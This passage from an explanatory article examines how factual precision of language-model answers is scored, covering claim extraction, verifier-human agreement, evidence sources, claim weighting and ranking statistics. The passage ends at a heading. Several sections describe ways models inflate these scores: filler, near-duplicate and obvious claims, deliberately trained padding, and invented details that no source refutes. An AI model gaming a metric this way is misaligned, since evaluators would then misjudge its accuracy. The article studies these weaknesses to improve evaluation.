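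Changing the model that extracts claims while keeping the prompt can have little effect on the score. Min and colleagues used one OpenAI model, and Wanner and colleagues used the same prompt with a cheaper one. For biographies by the three Alpaca models, the two sets of scores differed by at most 0.6 points. The largest gap, 8.2 points for ChatGPT, probably comes mostly from the different treatment of refusals. Models from different companies may differ more in how they split text.

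*More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026) measured how much extraction varies between runs of the same model and between different models. The study extracted opinions from simulated survey answers to measure how diverse the opinions were, and didn't check them against evidence. Yao ran DeepSeek v3.2 three times on 50 responses and measured the overlap between the lists, counting opinions with very similar meanings as the same. The average overlap was 0.95. Between DeepSeek and Kimi K2.5, it was only 0.57, so random variation between runs can explain little of the disagreement between the two models.

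The two models extracted a similar number of opinions per response, 12.3 and 13.3 on average, even though many of the opinions differed. In a separate trial, GPT-5.4-mini extracted about 16 because it split compound statements more finely.

Yet the choice between DeepSeek and Kimi as the extractor hardly affected Yao's conclusions. The study ranked 20 ways of prompting a model by the diversity of the resulting opinions, and the two extractors' rankings had a correlation of 0.986. Yao's measure averages the distances between all pairs of opinions, often with hundreds of opinions per question, so a few missing ones change little. Factual precision may be more sensitive to missing claims. In the Lindqvist answer, dropping the claim about 1974 would raise precision from 86% to 100%.

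## How often are the verdicts on single claims wrong or disputed?

Even if two pipelines extract the same claims from an answer, their verifiers may give different verdicts. Researchers usually test a verifier by comparing its verdicts on a sample of claims with human verdicts. When the claims are fairly simple, the verdicts match roughly 70% to 95% of the time. People agree with one another about as often, so human verdicts are an uncertain standard.

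### Agreement between verifiers and people

Amatya and colleagues tested VeriScore's verdicts on the 300 claims that two of them checked by hand. For each claim, the two annotators saw the question, the sentence the claim came from and up to ten search results, but not VeriScore's verdict. They could not search further or use what they already knew. They counted a claim as unsupported if the evidence didn't settle it.

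The two annotators agreed on 78% of the claims that both labelled, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.50. VeriScore matched them about as often, agreeing with one on 80% of claims and with the other on 75%. Where the annotators agreed with each other, VeriScore gave the same verdict 84% of the time, with a kappa of 0.65. The 84% doesn't show that VeriScore is more reliable than a person, because it leaves out every claim on which the annotators differed, and those were probably harder.

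VeriScore's errors were mostly rejections of claims that both annotators considered supported. Where the annotators agreed, it was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, which implies that about 28 of its 32 errors were of this kind. Amatya and colleagues conclude that VeriScore's precision is, if anything, too low. Since their sample balanced accepted and rejected claims, the 84% wouldn't apply to answers in which VeriScore accepts nine claims out of ten.

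Other researchers have made similar comparisons. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) compares GPT-5-nano's labels with those of two graduate students on 200 claims from the FActScore data. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compares three newer models with two annotators on claims from AI search systems. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had three annotators with full internet access judge 786 claims from biographies. They treated the majority verdict as correct and used it to test FActScore, SAFE and their own system, BAFE, which checks Wikipedia first and searches Google only for claims that Wikipedia doesn't support.

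| Audit | Verifier | Agreement with people | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amatya and colleagues | VeriScore | 80% and 75% | 78% |
| *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* | GPT-5-nano | 76.5% and 77% | 73% |
| *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* | Gemini 3 Flash | 90% and 95% | 88% |
| | GPT-5.2 | 82% and 94% | |
| | Grok 4.1 Fast | 80% and 90% | |
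| Zhao and colleagues | FActScore | 70% | kappa of 0.77 |
| | SAFE | 84% | |
| | BAFE | 89% | |

Where the table gives two figures, each is for one annotator. GPT-5.2's agreement with one annotator differs by 12 points from its agreement with the other, but the two judged different claims in that comparison. The annotators' 88% agreement with each other is based on only 49 claims.

BAFE's 89% agreement with people would be less impressive if nearly all the claims were true. BAFE counted between 90.5% and 94.5% of the claims in GPT-4o's biographies as supported, so on similar answers a program that accepted every claim might agree with people about as often.

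### Who is right when they differ?

SAFE agreed with human raters on 72% of about 16,000 claims, according to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*. In 2024 its developers reported that SAFE was right in 76 of a sample of 100 disagreements, and wrote that language model agents could achieve "superhuman rating performance". If that sample was typical, SAFE was right and the rater wrong on about 21% of all the claims, while the rater was right and SAFE wrong on at most 7%.

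Gary Marcus, a researcher and frequent critic of AI hype, objected that "superhuman" might only mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker". VentureBeat agreed that SAFE needed a comparison with expert fact-checkers, and that readers needed to know the raters' qualifications, pay and working methods. A 2025 dissertation, *Advancing AI Factuality via Comprehensive Evaluation*, gives this objection some support. Experts and crowd workers judged long answers in seven fields, and the crowd workers often missed factual errors that the experts reliably found. SAFE agreed with human verdicts more often (84%) in the audit by Zhao and colleagues, perhaps partly because those verdicts were better, although the claims were also different.

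OpenAI defended one of its graders in a similar way in the GPT-5 system card. This grader checks answers to typical ChatGPT requests for errors and is separate from the o3 pipeline that OpenAI ran on FActScore and LongFact questions. People independently judged claims the grader had extracted, and their verdicts matched the grader's on 75% of them. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did.

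In the card, OpenAI doesn't report how many claims the people judged, how often they agreed with each other, or how many of the disputed verdicts were the grader's mistakes. If the only possible verdicts were "correct" and "incorrect", only one side marked each disputed claim as incorrect. With a disagreement rate of 25%, the grader or the people must therefore have marked at least one claim in eight as incorrect. OpenAI may have selected a set of claims with many suspected errors, or errors may have been common in the answers.

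Expert verdicts aren't always a reliable standard either. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, had AI systems write research reports in answer to questions from PhD-level specialists, who then checked claims from the reports in their own fields. The researchers hid 143 test claims among the others, 120 with a planted error and 23 confirmed to be sound. The experts judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly, so they missed at least 33 of the 120 planted errors, even if they also got all 23 sound claims wrong.

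These claims were much harder to check than Lindqvist's birthplace. A single claim could take hours, and the experts had 40 to check in each report.

Huang and colleagues then allowed AI verifiers to challenge the experts' labels. A verifier that disagreed with a label had to present evidence, and the expert decided whether the verifier's case was stronger than the existing one. After three rounds with increasingly capable verifiers, the experts' accuracy on the test claims reached 90.9%. In the first round, experts corrected a wrong verdict after seeing the verifier's correct one on 22.4% of the test claims, and switched from a correct verdict to a wrong one on 2.8%.

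The improvement on the test claims is convincing because the researchers knew the answers in advance. The other labels are less independent of the systems they test. Two versions of DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own verifier, helped revise the labels and then scored highest on them, at 83.4% with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that revisions may adapt a benchmark to the tendencies of the verifiers involved, and plan to have experts recheck it periodically.

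On the same benchmark, SAFE was right 55.9% of the time and VeriScore 52.5%. Accepting every sentence would have scored about 59%. Both systems rejected around 60% of the supported sentences, often because they relied on search snippets when the evidence was spread across a whole paper. The scoring was also strict, since a sentence counted as rejected if the system rejected any claim in it.

### Four causes of a disputed verdict

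If a verifier and a person disagree about the claim that Lindqvist won the Halden Medal in 1974, the disagreement could have at least four causes, each requiring a different remedy.

| Cause | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | The verifier's search results don't mention the medal | A better search |
| Ambiguous claim | The committee chose her in 1974 but presented the medal in 1975 | A more precise claim, or a rule for such cases |
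| Verifier error | The page gives 1976, and the verifier or the person overlooks it | A more careful verifier |
| Real disagreement | Two reliable biographies give different years | A verdict that records the conflict |

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) distinguished ambiguity from error in the human verdicts on 1,749 claims from 14 benchmarks. Each verdict said whether a supplied document supported the claim, so no search was needed. Four language models judged the claims again. If a model disagreed with the human verdict and three AI judges approved of its reasoning, two of the researchers examined the case.

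This left 344 disputes. The researchers attributed 159 to ambiguity, 117 to a wrong human label and 68 to an error by the model. Therefore, at least 9.1% of the whole set was ambiguous and at least 6.7% was mislabelled. The researchers' own first judgments matched in only 52.4% of these disputes.

About 38% of the ambiguity came from incomplete or indirect information in the document, such as a surname where the claim gives a full name. Another 30% came from words or sentences with more than one reasonable reading. In 20% of cases, the verdict depended on outside knowledge. For example, one document mentioned "United" while the claim used "Red Devils", a nickname for Manchester United. Most of the rest concerned rounding, such as whether 1,000.3 supports a claim of 1,000.

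Removing ambiguous claims and correcting labels changed the ranking of the verifiers. MiniCheck, the small specialised model, fell from second to fifth of nine, behind OpenAI's o1 and two open reasoning models. The method may have contributed, because the researchers reconsidered a label only if at least one of four large models disagreed with it. If all four made the same mistake as the original annotators, the wrong label stayed.

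Selection may also explain why o1 scored lower than the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on the ambiguous claims. Seo and colleagues suggest that benchmarks label ambiguous cases inconsistently. But these claims were in the set because large models had disagreed with their labels, so another large model would probably disagree with many of them too. Comparing models with each other is more informative because it doesn't use the labels. The two best models, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with each other on 85% of the clear claims and 69% of the ambiguous ones.

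Huang and colleagues also examined cases where DeepFact-Eval's verdicts differed from the labels in older benchmarks. On ExpertQA, a set of answers to experts' questions, the verdicts differed from the human labels on 90 of 200 sentences. Fourteen of these weren't checkable statements (one suggested that the user narrow down the question, for example). Experts judged 30 of the others without seeing either verdict and agreed with DeepFact-Eval on 28.

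The result on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, was more balanced. In 12 of 29 disagreements between DeepFact-Eval and the benchmark, the benchmark's evidence didn't justify its label. Experts felt able to decide 10 of the other 17, and preferred the benchmark's explanation in six of those. Huang and colleagues checked only disagreements, so their estimates of DeepFact-Eval's accuracy still count its answer as right when the benchmark makes the same error.

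Faulty labels make it hard to tell how good the newest verifiers are. LLM-AggreFact, a public leaderboard, combines 11 datasets that pair each claim with a document. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reported a balanced accuracy of 79.51% for its system in November 2026, about the same as the best published result of 79.45%. The six published systems with the highest averages scored between 59% and 61% on the leaderboard's ExpertQA claims, but between 88% and 92% on another dataset, REVEAL. Bad labels could account for some of that gap. Seo and colleagues took 100 claims from the same ExpertQA data, 50 of them labelled unsupported. After they corrected labels and removed 14 ambiguous claims, 29 unsupported claims remained.

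The verifiers also make errors. GauntletScore combines three models, and Hobbs and Hinson report that two of them, used alone, each accepted about 89% of supported claims and rejected about 67% of unsupported ones. If 90 of 100 claims were supported, a verifier with those rates would wrongly reject about ten claims and correctly reject about seven, so more than half of its rejections would be mistakes. The third model, a general-purpose frontier model, was stricter but had about the same balanced accuracy.

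Judges can disagree because some are stricter than others. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), several models judged how well verbatim quotes supported clinical claims written by AI. GPT-5-mini rated 61% of the claims by Gemini 3.6 Flash as fully supported, while another judge rated 50% that way. Both rated more than 90% as at least partly supported, so they differed mainly over how complete the support had to be. Their agreement with a third judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ranged from a kappa of 0.53 to 0.85, depending on the judge and on which model had written the claims.

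Real disagreement is harder to remove because careful verifiers can reach different verdicts from different sources. One SciFact claim is that ADHD medication doesn't increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. The benchmark marks it as supported because a study found no increase. Newer research with longer follow-up reports a modest increase in cardiovascular disease, and DeepFact-Eval rejected the claim. The two findings concern somewhat different outcomes, so an expert could reasonably defend either verdict.

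### When the evidence is missing

The leaderboards that supply a document with each claim don't test how well a system finds evidence, which is one of the hardest parts of fact-checking. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) found that fact-checking systems were 14 to 22 points more accurate with evidence selected by human annotators than with the evidence the systems had retrieved. Poor evidence could also be worse than none. On a set of social media posts about the climate, Llama models judged claims less accurately with retrieved scientific abstracts than without them.

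A reliable source can still lack the relevant fact. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, which mentions that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. FActScore rejects this claim because it checks only Flaherty's Wikipedia page, and the fact appears on the film's page instead. Zhao and colleagues consider this limited coverage the main reason FActScore agreed with their annotators on only 70% of claims.

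Amatya and colleagues measured how the evidence source affects verdicts. They took biographies written by a base model and by models trained with five methods meant to improve factuality. VeriScore had checked the claims against web search results, and they used the same verifier to recheck them against passages from each person's Wikipedia article. For the models that wrote long answers, switching to Wikipedia changed about a quarter of the verdicts and lowered precision by about 20 percentage points. The base model's precision fell from 35.1% to 14.0%.

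The ranking of the methods also changed. The models trained with FactGRPO and FLAME had slightly lower precision than the base model with web search, but higher precision with Wikipedia. The difference for FactGRPO with Wikipedia was statistically significant. A researcher choosing between these methods could reach a different conclusion by changing only the evidence.

Web search supported nearly every claim that Wikipedia supported, but Wikipedia supported only about two fifths of the claims that web search supported. This is probably because Wikipedia covers less. The verifier may also have missed evidence that was in the article, because it received 25-word passages selected by keyword search. Web search isn't necessarily the better standard, since it can return unreliable pages or pages about someone else with the same name.

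### What is lost when "not found" counts as "false"

Pipelines that merge unconfirmed claims with contradicted ones, as VeriScore does, can hide how few claims are contradicted. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory and checked claims from them using three verdicts. For subjects with a Wikipedia page, 68.4% of the claims were supported, 30.5% were unverifiable and only 1.2% were refuted.

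If the only verdicts were supported and not supported, factual precision would be about 68%, the same as for a model whose other claims were all demonstrably false. Leaving out the unverifiable claims raises it to about 98%. The share of claims judged refuted, 1.2%, may still be too high. When a human annotator reviewed 99 verdicts, 33 of each kind, the number of refuted claims fell from 33 to 24.

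Neither 68% nor 98% is a good estimate of the share of claims that are true. The lower figure counts every unverifiable claim as false, including true but obscure ones. A model can raise the higher figure by inventing details about little-known people, because few sources would contradict them. For example, if a model invented a childhood illness for Lindqvist, a biography probably wouldn't mention that she never had it.

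In *LLMPEDIA* (2026), a later paper on the same project, the share of supported claims falls from 94% to 56% as the articles' subjects become more obscure, while the refuted share stays below 2%. The paper concludes that the model isn't asserting more falsehoods about obscure subjects, and that there is just less evidence available to check its claims. The figures don't establish this, because many of the unverifiable claims could be invented. A model probably knows less about obscure people, so it would have more gaps to fill by inventing.

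Many unconfirmed claims are probably true, as Amatya and colleagues' comparison of web search and Wikipedia suggests. Counting them as false lowers a model's score for stating facts that the evidence source leaves out. It also makes the model score lower on obscure subjects than on famous ones, even if its claims about both are equally accurate.

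## What happens when trivial claims count as much as important ones?

Even if every verdict is correct, factual precision gives every claim equal weight. Suppose an answer about a painkiller gives the inventor's nationality correctly but recommends ten times the safe dose, which could kill a reader. The verifier accepts the nationality and rejects the dose, and each counts as one claim in S/T, although the nationality hardly matters.

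A more general formula gives each claim its own weight:

P_w = total weight of the supported claims / total weight of all claims

Factual precision gives every claim a weight of 1, so one false claim in an answer with T claims lowers precision by 1/T, which is less in longer answers. With one false claim, precision is 90% for 10 claims, 95% for 20 and 99% for 100.

Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, tested how much an important error lowers the score. They had GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions in a paragraph each, then falsify the most important piece of information in each answer while changing as little else as possible. For example, it changed "Apache" to "Sioux" in an answer about which tribe Geronimo belonged to. On questions with a single correct answer, the average FActScore fell only from 82.6% to 76.6%. When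 GPT-4o removed the key information instead, the score was about 82.8%, although many of these answers presumably no longer answered the question.

### Three ways to score higher without a better answer

Additional supported claims usually raise the score, even if they don't make the answer more useful. Amatya and colleagues found several kinds of such claims in VeriScore's output.

One kind of trivial claim is filler. A model that was asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez replied that it had no information about him, then described garden designers in general. VeriScore accepted the claims that garden designers plan gardens, consider the climate and consider the soil type, which are true but not about Suarez.

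Near-duplicates have a similar effect. VeriScore counted the claim that Jessie Mae Brown Beavers was a "community leader" twice, once with "a" and once with "an". Of the four claims Amatya and colleagues print from her biography, VeriScore accepted both versions of this one and the claim that she was an activist, but rejected the claim that she was active in the civil rights movement in Mississippi. Precision on these four claims is 75%, or 67% without the duplicate.

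Generic truths are about the right subject but would be true of almost anyone similar. VeriScore accepted the claim that the singer Mindy Smith has been performing at festivals and venues across the United States, which probably applies to most working American singers. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a more extreme example, in which a biography of Joe Biden that repeated "Biden is a human" ten times could have perfect precision.

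### Removing irrelevant claims

Amatya and colleagues measured the effect of filler by having a language model label each claim as relevant or irrelevant to the prompt, then giving credit only for claims that were both supported and relevant. For models that answered at length, this lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general instructions that asked for facts. Each of these models included filler in 178 to 223 of its 490 biographies (36% to 46%). The untrained model lost the most on biographies, so filler isn't only a result of training models on factuality scores.

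The size of these drops also depends on whether irrelevant claims are removed from both S and T or only from S. On the general instructions, the untrained model's precision and its average number of supported claims both fell by about a fifth, which suggests that irrelevant claims were removed only from S. Suppose the Lindqvist answer added three true claims about zeolites in general, raising its precision from 6/7 to 9/10. Removing them from both S and T would restore 6/7, or 86%, but removing them only from S would give 6/10, or 60%, the same score as if all three were false.

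The filter is not very reliable. The two researchers who checked VeriScore's verdicts on 300 claims also labelled each claim's relevance. Where they agreed, the filter gave the same label 86% of the time, with a kappa of 0.62. It was right about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. The reported drops are therefore an upper bound on the effect of irrelevant claims. If the filter was also wrong about 45% of the supported claims it removed, a 12-point drop should have been closer to 7. The 55% may itself be too high, because the researchers had agreed to mark doubtful claims as irrelevant.

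A relevance filter doesn't solve the other two problems, because both versions of the "community leader" claim are relevant to a biography of Beavers, and so is the claim that she was a person.

### Selecting informative claims

Jiang and colleagues designed Core to remove repeated and obvious claims before verification. It works with any extractor:

1. The extractor lists the claims, and a model checks whether each one follows from the sentence it came from. At least a set share of the final selection must pass this check.
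2. Core gives each claim a weight based on how surprising it is. The user or a language model first writes some generic statements that are true of any subject of this kind, such as "Mara Lindqvist is a person" and "Mara Lindqvist exists". Another model estimates the probability P of the claim given these statements, and the weight is −log P.
3. Core looks for pairs of claims in which one entails the other. It may select only one claim from each such pair.
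4. Among the selections that meet these conditions, Core chooses the one with the highest total weight. The verifier checks only those claims.

Suppose the model gives "Mara Lindqvist was born" a probability of 0.99 and "Mara Lindqvist won the Halden Medal in 1974" a probability of 0.001. Using natural logarithms, their weights are about 0.01 and 6.9. More specific claims in the eleven-claim list entail its four trivial ones: "was born", "won a medal", "won the Halden Medal" and "worked on zeolites". Core should therefore return the original seven claims, and precision should fall from 10/11 to 6/7.

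The weights also discourage models from listing every possible answer. If a model doesn't know how a coin landed, it could write that the coin landed heads and tails. An extractor might list the whole statement and each half as separate claims. Core would keep only the whole statement, which is impossible and so less probable than the product of the two halves' probabilities, and the answer would score 0.

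Jiang and colleagues tested Core on models that they had deliberately trained to write obvious or repetitive biographies. The figures below are average factual precision:

| Biographies | FActScore (%) | FActScore with Core (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0 | 49.6 |
| Mistral, trained to state the obvious | 83.0 | 36.2 |
| Mistral, trained to repeat itself | 78.0 | 21.9 |
| GPT-2, trained to state the obvious | 82.2 | 0.7 |

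Without Core, the small 2019 model GPT-2 scored 28 points higher for stating the obvious than the much stronger Mistral did for ordinary biographies. Core reversed that ranking and changed the score of the ordinary biographies by less than 5 points. On medical questions, however, it lowered the score of Mistral's ordinary answers from 83.4% to 71.3%. Jiang and colleagues didn't compare the scores with human verdicts, so it is unclear which figure is more accurate.

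Core weights claims by how surprising they are, rather than how important. If the answer mentioned that Lindqvist kept a three-legged cat, that claim would probably receive a higher weight than her profession. Core uses the weights only to select claims and then counts each selected claim equally, so an answer about a painkiller would still be penalized no more for giving a dangerous dose than for getting a nationality wrong.

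### Grading claims and errors

Wanner and colleagues addressed importance more directly by having GPT-4o rank the claims in each answer by how much they mattered to the question, regardless of whether they were true, and label each one "vital", "okay" or "less important". On questions with a single answer, falsifying the key information lowered precision among the vital claims by 24 points, from 72.8% to 48.7%, and lowered FActScore by 6 points.

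The improvement was much smaller on open-ended questions, where the drop was 7 points compared with 5. GPT-4o labelled about 11 of 29 claims vital in these answers, so one false claim still had little effect. Wanner and colleagues note that it isn't clear whether someone's occupation matters more in a biography than their achievements or birthplace.

They also counted the answers with at least one unsupported vital claim. On single-answer questions, these made up 45% of the original answers and 90% of the falsified ones. Some of the original answers probably did contain important errors, but 45% is high enough that finding such a claim is only weak evidence that an answer was falsified. The test also favours the method, because GPT-4o both chose what to falsify and decided which claims were vital. A person with different ideas about importance might have falsified other claims.

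OpenAI's grader for typical ChatGPT requests distinguishes major from minor factual errors. According to the GPT-5 system card, the share of claims with any error was 65% lower for GPT-5's reasoning version than for o3, and the share of answers with at least one major error was 78% lower. Adding filler can't improve the second measure, because an answer that gives a dangerous dose counts as having a major error however many true claims it also contains.

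The two figures count different things, so they don't show that major errors fell more than minor ones. If the newer model made fewer claims per answer, fewer answers would contain a major error even if the mix of major and minor errors stayed the same. OpenAI's description of the test doesn't define "major". The 75% agreement between the grader and people was about whether claims were correct, not how serious the errors were.

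### Listing the important facts in advance

Researchers can count omissions as well as errors by deciding what a good answer should contain before grading it. The nugget method labels each expected piece of information, or nugget, as "vital" if a good answer must include it and "okay" if it is useful but not necessary. *The Great Nugget Recall* includes an automatically created list for a question about how African rulers contributed to the triangular slave trade. Its vital nuggets include the fact that the rulers exchanged slaves for firearms, and its okay nuggets include the fact that the trade increased slavery within Africa.

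GAMUT, the benchmark from *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, uses a more detailed version of this idea. Its 1,813 questions are the kind a person wearing smart glasses might ask about something in view, such as what a dish is and how to make it. Each question has a rubric, which is a list of checks (about 15 on average) divided into three tiers: answer-critical, valuable and context.

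The rubrics allow for questions with many acceptable answers. For example, if a question asks for dishes that use an ingredient and there are seven good answers, an answer-critical check might require any two. Each of the seven then has its own check in the valuable tier, so naming more dishes earns further credit. If the order of events matters, a separate check covers it.

For each check, a judge model decides whether the answer meets it, partly meets it, misses it or contradicts it. The score for a tier is

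s = (met + 0.5 × partly met − 2 × contradicted) / (met + partly met + missing + 2 × contradicted)

The total is 0.6 times the answer-critical score, plus 0.3 times the valuable score and 0.1 times the context score. If an answer meets five of six answer-critical checks and omits the sixth, its answer-critical score is 5/6, or 0.83. If it contradicts the sixth instead, that score is 3/7, or 0.43. With full marks in the other two tiers, the total is 0.90 with the omission and 0.66 with the contradiction.

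Filler and repetition don't raise a GAMUT score, because irrelevant claims meet no checks and each check can be met only once. But false claims on matters outside the rubric, such as an invented childhood illness, don't lower the score either, so GAMUT can't replace a measure of precision.

The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 58.7%. It missed 29% of the checks and contradicted only 4%, so most of its lost points came from omissions, which factual precision doesn't count. Gemini 3.1 Pro also drafted the rubrics. People revised them, but they may still have favoured the content it tends to include. When Claude Opus 4.8 replaced Gemini as the judge, the ranking stayed the same and no score changed by more than 1.8 points. That makes bias in the judge unlikely, but it doesn't rule out bias in the rubrics, which both judges used.

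### Do weights add another subjective judgement?

One objection to weighting is that people already disagree about verdicts, and weighting lets them disagree about importance too. Suppose two answers make the same seven claims about Lindqvist, except that answer A gives the wrong year for her medal and answer B gives the wrong year and place of birth. A genealogist might give a weight of 3 to her birth and nationality and 1 to everything else. A historian of chemistry might instead give the 3s to her work as a chemist and the two facts about the medal.

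| Claim | Genealogist's weight | Historian's weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year of birth | 3 | 1 | Right | Wrong |
| Place of birth | 3 | 1 | Right | Wrong |
| Nationality | 3 | 1 | Right | Right |
| Chemist | 1 | 3 | Right | Right |
| Writer | 1 | 1 | Right | Right |
| Year of the medal | 1 | 3 | Wrong | Right |
| Reason for the medal | 1 | 3 | Right | Right |

With equal weights, A scores 6/7 (0.86) and B scores 5/7 (0.71). With the genealogist's weights, A scores 12/13 (0.92) and B scores 7/13 (0.54), but with the historian's, A scores 10/13 (0.77) and B scores 11/13 (0.85). Both sets of weights are reasonable for their purpose. B scores higher whenever the year of the medal has more weight than the year and place of birth combined.

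It is uncertain how often people would disagree like this, because the clearest evidence is about relevance, which is a simpler question than importance. In the audit by Amatya and colleagues, the two researchers agreed on the relevance of 84% of claims, with a kappa of 0.54, which is only moderate agreement even though they had written rules and only two labels to choose from.

Agreement can be much higher when the question is narrower. In *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability*, Choi, Yun and colleagues (2026) split each question into smaller ones and had three crowd workers judge whether each claim helped answer each smaller question. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two coders, was 0.89 for questions with definite answers and 0.88 for open-ended ones. Many of these judgments were probably easy, since a claim about Lindqvist's birthplace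 obviously doesn't help explain her prize. Still, the result suggests part of the disagreement about relevance comes from vague questions.

Much less seems to be known about agreement on degrees of importance. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) have a language model rate reference facts from 1 to 5 for relevance and for salience. They use the combined ratings to weight recall, so that omitting an important fact lowers the score more. They define salience as how central a fact is to the topic, but in their prompt they have the model rate how important it is for answering the question, which is close to their definition of relevance. Recall changes when they rank the facts by only one of the two ratings. They don't report whether people would give the same ratings as the model.

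*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* gives some indirect evidence that such judgements are difficult. A general pool of annotators couldn't improve on the rubrics the model had drafted, so a small in-house team revised them while working closely with the researchers. By Krippendorff's standards, this close contact makes it harder to know whether another team would have assigned the same tiers.

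Another drawback of weights is that the score depends on fewer verdicts. On single-answer questions, GPT-4o labelled only about 4 of 22 claims vital. One wrong verdict therefore changes the precision of the vital claims by about 23 points, compared with less than 5 points if all claims count.

Equal weighting spares researchers an argument about which claims matter most, but it can still make some facts count more than others, depending mostly on how the extractor splits the text. In the seven-claim list, Lindqvist's medal counts twice and her nationality once, although nobody decided that the medal was twice as important.

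Disagreement about weights may also matter less for a benchmark than for a single answer. An estimate from GAMUT's published scores for each tier shows that if all three tiers counted equally, only two neighbouring pairs among the 14 models would swap places. GPT-4o would fall just below Qwen3-VL 235B, and Llama 4 Scout just below Qwen3-VL 8B.

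## When do these errors change which model looks better?

Scores can be several points off and still rank two models correctly, because an error that affects both models equally usually moves both scores in the same direction. The ranking may be wrong when an error affects one model more than the other, or when a scoring rule favors one model's way of answering.

### Verifier errors

Let p be the share of a model's claims that are true. A verifier's sensitivity is the share of true claims it accepts, and its specificity is the share of false claims it rejects. The pipeline then reports a precision of

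P = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

If the verifier has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, a model with 90% true claims scores 0.81 + 0.02, or 83%, and a model with 80% scores 0.72 + 0.04, or 76%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 7, but the better model still comes first. In general, the verifier multiplies the gap by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.7 here. The order would reverse only if this number were negative, which would mean the verifier did worse than random guessing.

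The gap also gets harder to see as models improve. With the same verifier, a model with 99% true claims scores 89.3% and a model with 98% true claims scores 88.6%. The scores differ by less than a point, although the second model makes twice as many errors.

This reasoning assumes that the verifier is equally accurate on both models' claims. Suppose its sensitivity is 0.85 for a model with 90% true claims and 0.95 for a model with 88%, while its specificity stays at 0.8. The first model scores 78.5% and the second 86.0%, so the less accurate model leads by 7.5 points. A much smaller difference in sensitivity would also reverse the ranking. If sensitivity is 0.9 on the first model's claims, the second model takes the lead once sensitivity on the second model's claims passes about 0.916.

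For example, one model might write about Lindqvist's prizes, which many websites list, and another about her early laboratory work, which only a local archive describes. Even if both were right, the verifier would reject more of the second model's claims. The switch from web search to Wikipedia as the evidence source, described earlier, is probably a real case, since it lowered some models' precision more than others' and changed their ranking.

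### Correcting a score

If researchers know how often the verdicts are right, they can estimate the real share of supported claims. In the audit by Amatya and colleagues, people confirmed 97% of the claims that VeriScore accepted and 65% of those it rejected, so 35% of its rejections were mistakes. For a reported precision of 35%, the corrected figure is

0.35 × 0.97 + 0.65 × 0.35 ≈ 0.57

This is only an illustration. The 97% and 65% exclude claims on which the annotators disagreed. They come from a sample that was balanced between accepted and rejected claims and mixed six models and two kinds of prompt. The 35% is the untrained model's average precision per biography, but the correction applies to a pool of claims. VeriScore accepted 12.0 of the 27.6 claims in that model's average biography, or 43%, which the correction raises to 62%.

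Comparing two corrected scores is even harder. Suppose a second model has a reported precision of 28%. If 97% of its accepted claims and 35% of its rejected ones are supported, as with the first model, its corrected score is 52%, and the gap between the models shrinks from 7 points to about 4. But those percentages depend on how many of a model's claims are supported overall. It may be more reasonable to assume that the verifier's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. They are about 0.60 and 0.98 for the first model, and applying them to the second gives a corrected score of 45% and a gap of 12 points. Both methods keep the models in the same order, but the second method's gap is nearly three times as large.

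Researchers could avoid both assumptions by measuring the verifier's accuracy separately for each model, but people would have to check many claims. Amatya and colleagues sampled 50 claims per model, which left an average of about 14 rejected claims per model on which the annotators agreed. With a sample that small, an estimate of 65% for one model would have a margin of error of about 25 points. To measure a difference in sensitivity to within 2 points when both values are near 0.9, people would have to check about 1,700 true claims from each model, even if the claims were independent.

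### Claims from the same answer

Claims in one answer usually aren't independent. If a model confuses Mara Lindqvist with another chemist, it may get her birth, nationality and medal all wrong. Checking all three claims then reveals less than checking one claim in each of three answers.

Statisticians measure this with the within-answer correlation, ρ. It is 0 if an error in one claim says nothing about the others, and 1 if the claims in an answer are always all right or all wrong. For answers with m claims each, the number of independent claims that would carry the same information is

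total claims / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If 500 answers contain 25 claims each, and claims in the same answer have a correlation of 0.2, the 12,500 claims carry as much information as about 2,150 independent ones (12,500 divided by 1 + 24 × 0.2, or 5.8). At 80% precision, the 95% margin of error is about ±1.7 points, compared with ±0.7 if the claims are assumed to be independent. For the difference between two models that answered separate sets of questions, it is ±2.4 points instead of ±1.0. A researcher who assumed independence would report a 2-point lead as statistically significant when it could easily be chance.

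More claims per answer add very little information. If claims in the same answer have a correlation of 0.2, an answer of any length carries no more information than five independent claims, so the 500 answers could never be worth more than 2,500 independent claims, however finely an extractor split them. Checking only 5 of the 25 claims in each answer would cut the number of checks by four fifths and still keep nearly two thirds of the information.

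When both models answer the same questions, researchers can compare them question by question. This usually narrows the margin of error on the difference between their scores, because a question about an obscure person tends to lower both. Amatya and colleagues compared models this way.

### Rules that change the score

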